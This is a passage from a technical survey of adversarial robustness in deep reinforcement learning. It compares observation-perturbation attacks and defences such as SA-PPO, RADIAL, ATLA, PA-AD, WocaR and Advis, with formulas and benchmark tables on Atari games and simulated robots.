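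The corrected constant follows from a bound on the Q-values. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, every Q-value lies between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a probability $D$ from one action to another at a single step lowers the expected return by at most $2RD/(1-\gamma)$. The attacker can do this at every step, and the discounted number of steps is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total loss is at most $2RD/(1-\gamma)^2$.

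For $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the constant is 20,000. Returns can then differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if the attacker can shift less than 1% of the action probability. The bound is too loose to predict an agent's return under attack, but it shows that training can target how much the attacker can shift the action probabilities.

### From the bound to a smoothness penalty

The method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

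$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s),\pi_\theta(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $D$ is a measure of how far the action choice moves, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The bound involves the worst state, which is impractical to find, so the penalty is a sum over the states the agent visits. The attack enters only through the penalty, and the agent acts on clean observations throughout training, so it avoids gathering the poor data that an attacked agent would.

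The best choice of $D$ depends on the learning algorithm. PPO for robots draws each action from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu(s)$ comes from the network. Total variation is awkward to compute for such distributions, but it is never more than $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, where $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence. With a spread $\Sigma$ that doesn't depend on the state,

$$D_{KL}=\tfrac12\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

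SA-PPO penalizes the KL divergence between the agent's action distributions before and after its observation is perturbed. If a joint's commands have a standard deviation of 0.5 and an attack shifts their mean by 0.1, the divergence is 0.02, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 0.1.

DDPG always picks the same action for the same observation, so even a tiny change in the action gives a total variation of 1. SA-DDPG therefore treats each action as if it had a little random noise added. For small changes, the total variation is then roughly proportional to the distance between the two actions, so SA-DDPG uses that distance, $\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2$, as the penalty.

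A DQN picks the action $a^*$ with the highest Q-value. Its choice either changes or doesn't, which gives a gradient method nothing to follow. SA-DQN instead penalises the lead that a rival action can gain over $a^*$:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

If the worst permitted observation gives $a^*$ a Q-value of 4.4 and another action 4.6, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty stops falling once the Q-value of $a^*$ exceeds every other action's by a small margin $c$ for every permitted observation.

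All three versions start with a small or zero budget and raise it during training. For example, SA-DQN trains for 1.5 million frames without the penalty, raises $\varepsilon$ to its full value over the next 4 million, and keeps it there for the last half million.

A smoothness penalty helps most when similar observations call for similar actions. In the two-room example, the penalty can only push the robot towards ignoring what it observes. The designer has to choose $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ so that the agent still responds to differences that call for different actions.

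### Two ways to find the worst observation

Each penalty contains a maximum over all the observations in $B(s)$, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. A gradient search can approximate it. The search starts near the true observation, takes small steps that increase the penalty, and returns to the permitted set whenever it leaves. SA-DQN uses a search of this kind called projected gradient descent (PGD). For SA-PPO and SA-DDPG, the gradient is zero at the true observation because the change in action is smallest there, so the search adds random noise to each step, as in Langevin training. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps for PPO and five for DDPG. The search may miss the worst observation, which makes the penalty too low.

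The alternative is to calculate limits on the network's output. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, replaces each input with a range and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1-3x_2+1$, both inputs are 0.5, and each can change by up to $\varepsilon=0.1$. The neuron's normal output is 0.5. Its lowest output is $2(0.4)-3(0.6)+1=0$ and its highest is $2(0.6)-3(0.4)+1=1$, so the next layer receives the range from 0 to 1.

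The final ranges contain every output that an allowed perturbation could cause, but they are often too wide because the method does not track how neurons depend on one another. If two neurons both output $x_1$ and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Convex relaxation is tighter than interval bounds. It replaces each non-linear step in the network with simpler limits, such as straight lines above and below the curve, and can track which values depend on the same inputs. Zhang and colleagues combined it with interval bounds to get an upper limit on the penalty. Lowering this limit during training also limits the worst-case penalty at the states in the training batch. The method can also prove that no permitted perturbation changes the agent's action in a given state.

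Both methods slow training. On one graphics card, training took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 for SA-DQN with gradient search, and 50 for SA-DQN with convex relaxation. The extra time matters less for small robot policies because simulating the robot takes up most of the training time.

### RADIAL

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, put interval bounds directly into the training loss. Their framework, RADIAL, minimises

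$$\kappa\,\mathcal L_{\text{nom}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{nom}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ accounts for attacks. They designed $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ in two ways.

The first design uses an upper bound on the ordinary loss under any permitted perturbation. For PPO, it takes the lowest probability an attack could make the agent assign to each action that turned out better than expected, and the highest probability for each action that turned out worse. Training then raises the lowest probabilities and reduces the highest ones.

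The second design, which worked better for DQN, penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions' Q-values. For the chosen action $a$ and a rival $y$, the penalty is

$$Q_{\text{diff}}\cdot\max\big(0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12Q_{\text{diff}}\big),$$

where $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is how much better $a$ is than $y$ without an attack (zero if it is no better), and the bars mark the upper and lower limits. Suppose $a$ has a Q-value of 5 and a lower limit of 4. A rival with a Q-value of 3 and an upper limit of 4.5 adds $2\times(4.5-4+1)=3$ to the loss. A rival with a Q-value of 4.9 and an upper limit of 6 overlaps far more but adds only about 0.2, because switching to it would cost the agent almost nothing. SA-DQN's penalty lacks this distinction and treats every change of action as equally bad.

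Interval bounds made RADIAL faster to train than SA-DQN, taking 17 hours in total instead of 35 on the same hardware. A later paper, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), builds on RADIAL and also uses the overlap design for DQN.

### Results on Atari games

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the methods on four Atari games. They trained the robust agents with a budget of $\varepsilon=1/255$, or one grey level, and tested them with ten-step PGD attacks on every frame at that budget and at larger ones. The table gives the average return over 20 runs.

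| Game | Method | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
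| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

Both methods kept nearly all of their clean return under perturbations at the training budget. Training with SA-DQN lowered the clean return by about 12% in Freeway and 7% in BankHeist, while training with RADIAL lowered it by almost nothing. RADIAL was also more robust at five times the training budget, especially in Pong and RoadRunner.

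Some undefended agents are less fragile than a DQN. An undefended A3C agent kept 1,103 of its 1,109 points in BankHeist at a budget of 1/255, although its score fell to 115 at 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute its greater robustness partly to the pooling layers in its network, which dampen small changes, and partly to its more random training.

SA-DQN worked better when trained with bounds from convex relaxation than with gradient search (PGD). In tests by Zhang and colleagues with perturbations of up to 1/255, the convex relaxation version scored about 44,700 under attack in RoadRunner, and the PGD version about 20,400. The bounds also let them prove that no permitted perturbation would change any of the agent's actions in their Pong test games, which guarantees the score in those games.

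Such a guarantee is rarely possible. If an attack might change the action at 30 steps, with two possible actions each time, there are $2^{30}$, or about a billion, sequences to check. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a shortcut called Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At each step, it uses the bounds to list the actions that an attack might cause, then takes the one with the lowest Q-value. On this measure, in RoadRunner at 1/255, SA-DQN scored 0 and RADIAL scored 45,770, although SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD. The zero may partly reflect loose bounds, which can include actions that no real attack could cause, but surviving one attack is still weak evidence of robustness.

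RADIAL also worked on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. The researchers trained PPO agents on 200 levels and tested them on the full range of levels. In Fruitbot, both the ordinary agent and the RADIAL agent had a return of 26.1 without perturbations. Perturbations of up to 5/255 reduced the ordinary agent's return to 8.5 but the RADIAL agent's only to 25.8. However, RADIAL sometimes clearly lowered the return on unperturbed observations. In Jumper, its return on the training levels was 6.6, compared with 8.7 for ordinary PPO.

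All of these budgets limit the change to each pixel. The methods do not directly protect against a change in brightness or contrast that exceeds the budget, or against changes in the environment itself.

### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on three simulated robots, with budgets of 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d. These budgets apply to normalised sensor readings, so they cannot be compared with the pixel budgets. Each agent faced five kinds of attack, and the table gives its clean return followed by its lowest average return under any attack.

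| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO, half of steps under attack | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| SA-PPO, gradient search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The penalty improved the return under attack on every robot, and gradient search did better than bounds, the reverse of the result on Atari. But the Hopper and Walker2d agents still lost half or more of their return under attack. The Humanoid agent, which observes 376 numbers, kept over 90% with gradient search and also performed better without attacks. The researchers trained at least 15 agents with each method, and Humanoid's improvement without attacks was consistent.

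SA-DDPG also helped on all five tasks tested. With a budget of 0.2 on the four-legged Ant, the strongest attack cut ordinary DDPG's reward from 1,487 to 142, while the reward for SA-DDPG with gradient search fell from 2,186 to 2,007. On Ant, training DDPG on attacked observations produced a less robust agent than ordinary training did.

The choice of attack strongly affected the scores. On Hopper, random noise lowered ordinary PPO's return only to 2,915, while an attack that maximised the change in the agent's action lowered it to 1,505. The Robust Sarsa attack lowered it to 779. This attack learns the Q-values of the finished policy, then searches for observations that lead to low-value actions.

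When Oikarinen and colleagues compared RADIAL with SA-PPO on robots, they used only the attack that maximises the change in action. On Walker2d, this attack with a budget of 0.075 lowered RADIAL's score from 5,252 to 4,475 and SA-PPO's from 3,776 to 3,264. The Robust Sarsa attack had lowered SA-PPO's scores far more in the earlier tests, so the comparison doesn't show how well RADIAL's robot policies withstand stronger attacks. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO outperformed both robust methods up to a budget of 0.075 and collapsed only at 0.15.

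### Teams of robots on a shared grid

In May 2026, *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* applied the SA-PPO penalty to teams. Four simulated robots had to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid, each observing only the 5-by-5 area around it. All four used the same network, so they shared its weaknesses, and one robot's wrong turn could block the others.

The training method, Adv-PPO, combines the penalty with a weaker one for random noise. It also replaces about 30% of the observations in each update with attacked ones, although the robots still gather their data from clean observations. The attacks target a frozen copy of an ordinary policy. In early trials they targeted the policy in training, which soon lost nearly all the randomness it needed to explore. The method keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack, since the version that scored best on clean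 observations was often fragile.

A second method fine-tunes the resulting policy with MACER, a technique from image classification. MACER adds random noise to each observation and trains the policy to prefer the same action by a clear margin. The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their goals, without attacks and under 21 combinations of attack type and strength.

| Training | Clean | Average under attack | Worst attack |
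|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |

Applying MACER after training, by having a new policy copy the finished one, reduced clean success to 57.5%. The copy reached situations the original had never encountered, so it had no examples to follow there. MACER worked only when the policy trained on situations it reached itself.

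The experiment was small, with one grid size, one team size and 30 episodes for each attack. Both the ordinary and the Adv-PPO policies came from a single training run. The PGD attack also appears weak. With ten steps and five random starts, at a budget of 0.20, it left the undefended policy with 72.5% success, whereas the paper reports that a single FGSM step at the same budget reduced it to 2.5%. A good multi-step search should do at least as much damage as one step, so the defended policies' scores under PGD may overstate their robustness.

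## Does training against a learned observation attacker give better protection?

The smoothness penalty limits how far an attack can change the agent's action in any one state. But near danger, even a small change of action can be disastrous, and attacks that choose each perturbation separately often fail to exploit this. For example, in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, an ordinary Q-learning agent had to reach a gold square while avoiding bombs, and earned 4.08 on average without an attack. A ten-step gradient attack changed the agent's action in 28% of the states it visited but only lowered its return to 4.06. A DQN trained as the attacker, with the same perturbation budget, lowered the return to −18.12.

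A planning attacker can do more harm by first letting the agent do well. Suppose an agent at a junction can take a cliff path worth 10 or a meadow path worth 5. A one-step attack pushes it away from its preferred choice, so it takes the meadow path and earns 5 instead of 10. A planning attacker lets it take the cliff path, then makes it step off the cliff. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses examples like this to prove that four common types of one-step attack can all miss the most harmful strategy.

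### Training the agent and the attacker in turn

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses PPO to train a second neural network as the attacker. At each step, this network receives the true state and outputs a change to every number the agent observes, clipped to the budget. The attacker can learn without access to the agent's weights.

On the simulated four-legged Ant, an ordinary PPO agent had a return of 5,687 when it was not attacked. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the robot hardly moved and the return fell to 268. The learned attacker made the robot walk backwards, which reduced the return to −872.

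The same paper uses this attacker for training, in a method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). As in RARL, the agent and the adversary take turns learning, but the adversary perturbs observations instead of applying forces. The agent learns from the perturbed observations, and it performed worse when the researchers used the true states in its updates instead.

ATLA can also give the agent a memory by using a recurrent network (an LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. Memory helps because a fixed attacker turns the task into a partially observable MDP. For example, a robot that has just moved east from a known position can give less weight to an observation that places it west of that position. In a small grid world, an attacker that could shift the agent's observed position by one cell made a memoryless agent run into a trap repeatedly. This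 agent used an exact table of values, so neural networks did not cause the failure. A controller with eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of the attack.

The table gives the clean return on four simulated robots, followed by the lowest return under six types of attack. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
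|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness penalty) | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

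The learned attacker, the memory and the penalty worked best together. Memory without adversarial training gave little protection, since the return of an ordinary PPO agent with an LSTM still fell to −513 on Ant. ATLA without the penalty also did poorly on Ant, where each observation contains 111 numbers, compared with 17 or fewer for the other robots. On Hopper, the penalty alone did not match ATLA at any strength tested, and the highest setting cut the clean return to 1,436. ATLA needed 5 million training steps on the three smaller robots, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

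### Choosing the direction of harm

ATLA's attacker has to output one number for every number the agent observes. On Atari that means 28,224 numbers per step, although the games have at most 18 actions. PA-AD, a method by Sun and colleagues, therefore splits the attack into two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, selects how the agent's behaviour should change. An "actor" then uses the gradients of the agent's network to find a perturbation that causes that change.

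If the agent always takes its highest-rated action, the director names the action it should take instead. If the agent chooses at random, the director specifies which action probabilities to raise and which to lower, and the actor pushes them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the most harmful attacks always pushes as far as possible in some direction, so the director only has to learn the direction. The director receives the whole image, but its output is no larger than the agent's list of actions, so the method scales to images. The attacker needs access to the agent's weights, but developers have that access when they attack their own agent during training.

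In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 (about a twentieth of a grey level), FGSM reduced a DQN's score from 21 to −10. An attacker that directly learned the pixel changes reduced it only to 20, while PA-AD reduced it to −21, the lowest possible score. Both learned attackers trained for the same number of steps.

PA-AD also showed that earlier robustness scores were too high. The best ATLA agent on Ant had kept a return of 3,765 under all previous attacks, but PA-AD reduced that to 220. Sun and colleagues then used PA-AD as the training attacker, a method they call PA-ATLA. The table gives clean returns and the lowest returns under any attack, now including PA-AD. The ATLA agents in the table have both memory and the penalty.

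| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| ATLA | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |

PA-ATLA had the highest worst-case return on every robot, but some of its protection was specific to the attacker it trained against. On Hopper, its return was 2,521 under PA-AD, its training attacker, and 1,529 under ATLA's attacker. The ATLA agent's return under ATLA's attacker was 1,772.

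PA-ATLA also worked on images. In BankHeist, with a budget of 3/255, the PA-AD attack cut the score of an ordinary agent trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, from 1,228 to 284. The score fell from 948 to 521 for an agent trained against FGSM, from 1,029 to 644 for one trained with the smoothness penalty, and from 1,076 to 757 for the PA-ATLA agent.

Agents trained with provable bounds withstood PA-AD, the stronger attack, when those bounds were tight. In BankHeist, with perturbations of up to 1/255, SA-DQN kept its full return of 1,237, and its bounds ruled out any change of action in over 98% of cases. In RoadRunner, with perturbations of up to 3/255, a RADIAL agent's return fell from 39,102 without an attack to 9,808 under a 30-step gradient attack and 1,366 under PA-AD.

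### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training an attacker is expensive. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that the alternating methods take twice as many training steps and had been limited to algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from data that the current policy has just gathered. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, instead estimate what an attacker could achieve from data that ordinary training already collects. Their method, WocaR, defines a worst-case Q-value:

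$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that some permitted observation could make the agent take in the next state $s'$. The right-hand side is a contraction, so repeated updates converge to the return under the strongest attack.

Suppose a robot can walk beside a ditch or across an open field, and an attack can turn "forward" into "slightly left" on either route. Beside the ditch, "forward" is worth 10 and "slightly left" is worth −20. In the field, both are worth about 8. The smoothness penalty is the same on both routes because the attack changes the action equally. The worst-case Q-value is −20 beside the ditch and about 8 in the field, so a robot trained with it learns to avoid the ditch.

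WocaR trains an extra network to estimate worst-case Q-values from recorded transitions, using convex relaxation to bound the set of actions an attack could cause. This bound may include actions that no real attack can produce, so the estimates tend to be too low. The policy learns to prefer actions with high values under both ordinary and worst-case conditions. WocaR also adds a smoothness penalty, weighted more heavily in states where the best and worst actions have very different values, such as when the ball is near the paddle in Pong.

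In BankHeist, with perturbations of up to 3/255, WocaR earned a return of 754 under PA-AD, compared with 489 for SA-DQN and 508 for RADIAL. The three had similar returns without an attack. WocaR took about 18 hours to train, roughly as long as RADIAL and half as long as SA-DQN. On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues report that WocaR earned 20% more return than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training steps and half the time. The PA-ATLA agent had learned to hop on one leg, possibly because it had overfitted to its attacker, while the WocaR agent lowered its body.

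### Adversarial importance sampling

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, remove the extra network as well. Their method, Advis, reuses the episodes from ordinary PPO training. It uses importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, to give more weight to episodes that would be more common under attack.

Suppose an agent takes a good action, worth 10, in eight of ten unattacked episodes and a bad one, worth 0, in the other two. An attack could make both actions equally likely. Each good episode then gets a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and each bad one a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The weighted average is $(8\times0.625\times10)/10=5$, which is the agent's expected return under that attack.

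For a longer episode, the weight after step $t$ is the product

$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k|s_k)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data and $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ approximates its behaviour under the worst attack. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Run several full episodes with the current policy and no attack.
2. In each recorded state, use convex relaxation to bound the average action that permitted observations could cause.
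3. If the recorded action turned out better than expected, choose the average within these bounds that makes it least likely. Otherwise, choose the one that makes it most likely.
4. Calculate the weights $\rho_t$ and use them to estimate the worst-case return.
5. Update the policy with the ordinary PPO loss plus an extra loss. The extra loss either rewards a high worst-case estimate or penalises the gap between clean and worst-case returns.

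The formula multiplies the ratios from every step, so the weights can become extreme in long episodes. If every ratio is 0.95, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.006 and the episode barely counts, while ratios slightly above 1 can make a few episodes dominate the estimate. Advis therefore computes weights over short stretches of each episode and, in its most stable version, rescales them at each step to sum to one. It also raises the budget from zero to its full value over the first 75% of training, which keeps the attacked policy close to the one that gathered the data.

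The estimate is less exact than in the ten-episode example. Step 3 picks the worst average separately for each recorded action, but a real attacker must choose one observation to show the agent before the agent draws its action. Whether an action counts as better than expected also depends on its value without an attack. The method therefore optimises an approximation of the worst case, and stronger evidence of its robustness must come from attacking the trained agents.

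### A comparison on the same robots

Andam and colleagues retrained agents with six methods for 2 million steps each, using the same small network without memory. They tested each method on its own, so the ATLA agents also lacked the smoothness penalty. For each agent, they then searched a large set of learned attackers for the most damaging one. The table gives the return without an attack, the lowest return under attack, and the training time on HalfCheetah relative to ordinary PPO.

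| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.0 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 3.9 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.1 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 1.4 |

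Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots but a lower clean return on Hopper and Walker2d. Its time of 1.4 is for a batch size close to that of the other methods. With more simulations in parallel, it took less time than ordinary PPO. Training against a learned attacker gave clearly better protection than the smoothness penalty only on Walker2d, and only when the attacker was PA-AD.

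The test conditions were less favorable to the ATLA methods than those in their original papers. Memory and the penalty had contributed much of ATLA's robustness, and these methods also perform worse with short training. When Sun and colleagues cut PA-ATLA's training on Walker2d from 5 million steps to 2 million, its return under PA-AD fell from 2,248 to 1,072. The comparison therefore shows that a learned attacker is not enough by itself, but it does not show that the full ATLA method is worse than Advis.

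WocaR's poor results may be partly due to differences in code. Andam and colleagues found that its original program left out the weighting of important states and calculated its bounds for a perturbation of 0.01 on every task, whatever the real budget. They also found that the original code for the smoothness penalty used too little noise in its gradient search early in training. Several later programs inherited this error, so some published comparisons may have understated how well the penalty can work.

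Advis's lead on Walker2d also depends on how many attackers are counted. The smoothness penalty did better there when the average included more than the most damaging 2% of attackers. Results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2,100 for the penalty's worst-case return of 401. No single version of the extra loss was best on every robot, so Advis needs tuning for each task. Its advantage on Hopper almost disappeared when A3C replaced PPO, with a worst-case return of 996 against 992 for the penalty.

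### Linked perturbations and a choice of policies

The methods so far assume an attacker that can use its full budget afresh at every step. Real sensor errors often drift instead. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a limit on how much the perturbation $\eta_t$ can change between steps:

$$\|\eta_t\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|\eta_t-\eta_{t-1}\|\le\bar\varepsilon .$$

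If a position reading can be wrong by up to 3 metres but the error can change by only 0.5 metres per step, an attacker needs 12 steps to move the error from 3 metres east to 3 metres west. Without the second limit, one step is enough. The second limit only removes attacks, so an agent that withstands every attack allowed by the first limit alone also withstands every attack allowed by both. But it may be needlessly cautious, for instance by preparing for sudden jumps in the error when the sensor only drifts.

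Their method, GRAD, treats training as a game between agents and attackers and keeps a population of each. It finds an approximate equilibrium between the two populations, then trains a new agent and a new attacker, each against the other side's equilibrium mixture. It adds both to the populations and repeats. The final agent has therefore trained against a range of attackers, so it is less likely to overfit to one.

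Worst-case training keeps a single cautious policy, which gives up some return even when nobody attacks. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this loss with PROTECTED, a method that keeps several policies and lets the agent choose among them after deployment. A bandit algorithm learns from the returns the agent receives and shifts the choice towards the policy that has been performing better.

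The set of policies must be small for the agent to adapt quickly, so during training PROTECTED searches for non-dominated policies, those that no mixture of the others can match under every attack. This approach suits tasks that an agent repeats many times. It offers less protection where a single failure is catastrophic, because the agent must lose reward before it can detect an attack.

### Making Q-learning accurate everywhere

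In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) question whether robustness has to reduce clean return. They assume that the best action in the true state is also the best action in every slightly perturbed state the attacker can show. An agent with perfectly accurate Q-values would then act correctly under attack, and the ordinary optimal policy would also be the optimal robust policy.

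A real DQN is fragile, on this account, because its Q-values are inaccurate in some places. Ordinary training reduces the average Bellman error, which is the difference between a Q-value and its update target. If the error is 10 in one state and zero in 999 others, the average is only 0.01, but an attacker can seek out the bad state. The researchers therefore aim to reduce the largest error, $\|TQ-Q\|_\infty$, where $T$ is the ordinary Bellman update. Because $T$ is a contraction,

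$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{\|TQ-Q\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a largest error of 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, every Q-value is within 1 of its true value. The agent then picks the best action whenever that action's true Q-value exceeds every other action's by more than 2. No algorithm can check every possible image, so CAR-DQN minimises an approximation of the largest error. The trained agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

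The assumption is plausible for a change of one grey level per pixel, which does not change where the ball appears in Pong. It fails when the attacker can make one situation look like another that calls for a different action, as in the two-room example, where no policy can do well in both rooms.

### Acting pessimistically while learning greedily

When observations are ambiguous, an agent can consider all the states it might be in. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, let the agent track the set $M$ of true states consistent with its past observations and actions. Each new observation removes states that are too far away to have produced it, and each action moves the remaining ones forward. When the agent observes $\tilde s$, it chooses

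$$\arg\max_a\;\min_{m\in M\cap B(\tilde s)}Q(m,a),$$

the action with the best worst case. Their method uses the same caution in the learning target, so its robustness could come from the learned values, from the cautious choice of action, or from both.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* separates these effects with a method called PB-GT. It starts from a Q-table trained without attacks, then repeats these steps:

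1. Find the permitted observation that leads the cautious agent to the most harmful action, and show it to the agent.
2. Let the agent act by the worst-case rule, with occasional random actions.
3. Update the Q-value of the true state with the ordinary target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$.
4. Update the set of possible states.

After training, the agent stops using the set and takes the action with the highest Q-value for the state it observes. If PB-GT were robust, training under attack would protect the agent without extra computation at test time.

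The main experiment used a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent received −1 for each step, +10 for gold and −10 for a bomb. The attacker could shift the agent's observed position by one cell. An agent that wandered until the 1,000-step limit scored −1,000. The researchers tested each set of Q-values with both the ordinary and the worst-case rule, over 500 training runs. The table gives average returns. The last column uses each run's lowest return from tests with no attack and with each of 21 trained attackers.

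| Learned Q-values | Rule at test time | Clean | Attackers trained against that rule | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Ordinary | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Ordinary | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

PB-GT was nearly as weak under attack as ordinary Q-learning. Switching from the ordinary rule to the worst-case rule raised the lowest return in 90% of runs with pessimistic Q-values and in 76% of runs with PB-GT's Q-values. Pessimistic learning targets added a smaller benefit. But in about 70% of episodes without an attacker, the worst-case rule left the agent wandering until the time limit. The agent usually still considered three or four cells possible, and avoiding the bomb kept it from reaching the gold.

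In the continuous version of the grid, the cautious agent kept a return of 1.34 against a learned attacker, compared with −14.06 for PB-GT, and gave up little return when there was no attacker. The third task was CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. Random noise cut an ordinary agent's average from 500 steps to 291. The same agent kept all 500 when it used the worst-case rule, with no further training. The sets of possible states in these two tasks relied on the exact equations of motion, which a robot in the field would not have.

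PB-GT failed because its update uses the true states and the ordinary target, so with enough experience it learns the same values as ordinary Q-learning, whatever the attacker does. ATLA's agents learn from the perturbed observations, so this result is not evidence against ATLA. The worst-case rule that did provide protection made each decision about 7 times slower on the 5-by-5 grid, 2 times slower on the continuous grid and 34 times slower on CartPole, where a decision still took only about a millisecond.

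## How can one tell whether a trained agent is robust?

An agent's worst-case return is the lowest return that any permitted attack can cause. Nobody can try every attack, so researchers report the lowest return among those they ran. If that is 3,000, the worst-case return is at most 3,000, and a better attacker may still reduce the agent's return to 200, much as PA-AD did to the best ATLA agent on Ant. A certificate is a proof that no permitted attack can push the return below a stated minimum, so it gives a lower bound on the worst case.

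### Tuning the attacker

A learned attacker with poorly chosen learning rates or other settings learns little, which makes a weak defence look strong. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They used 432 configurations of PA-AD to attack each of the six defences from their comparison of training methods. The configurations covered every combination of six learning rates for the attacker's policy, six for its value estimates, two activation functions, three exploration settings and two limits on the size of policy updates.

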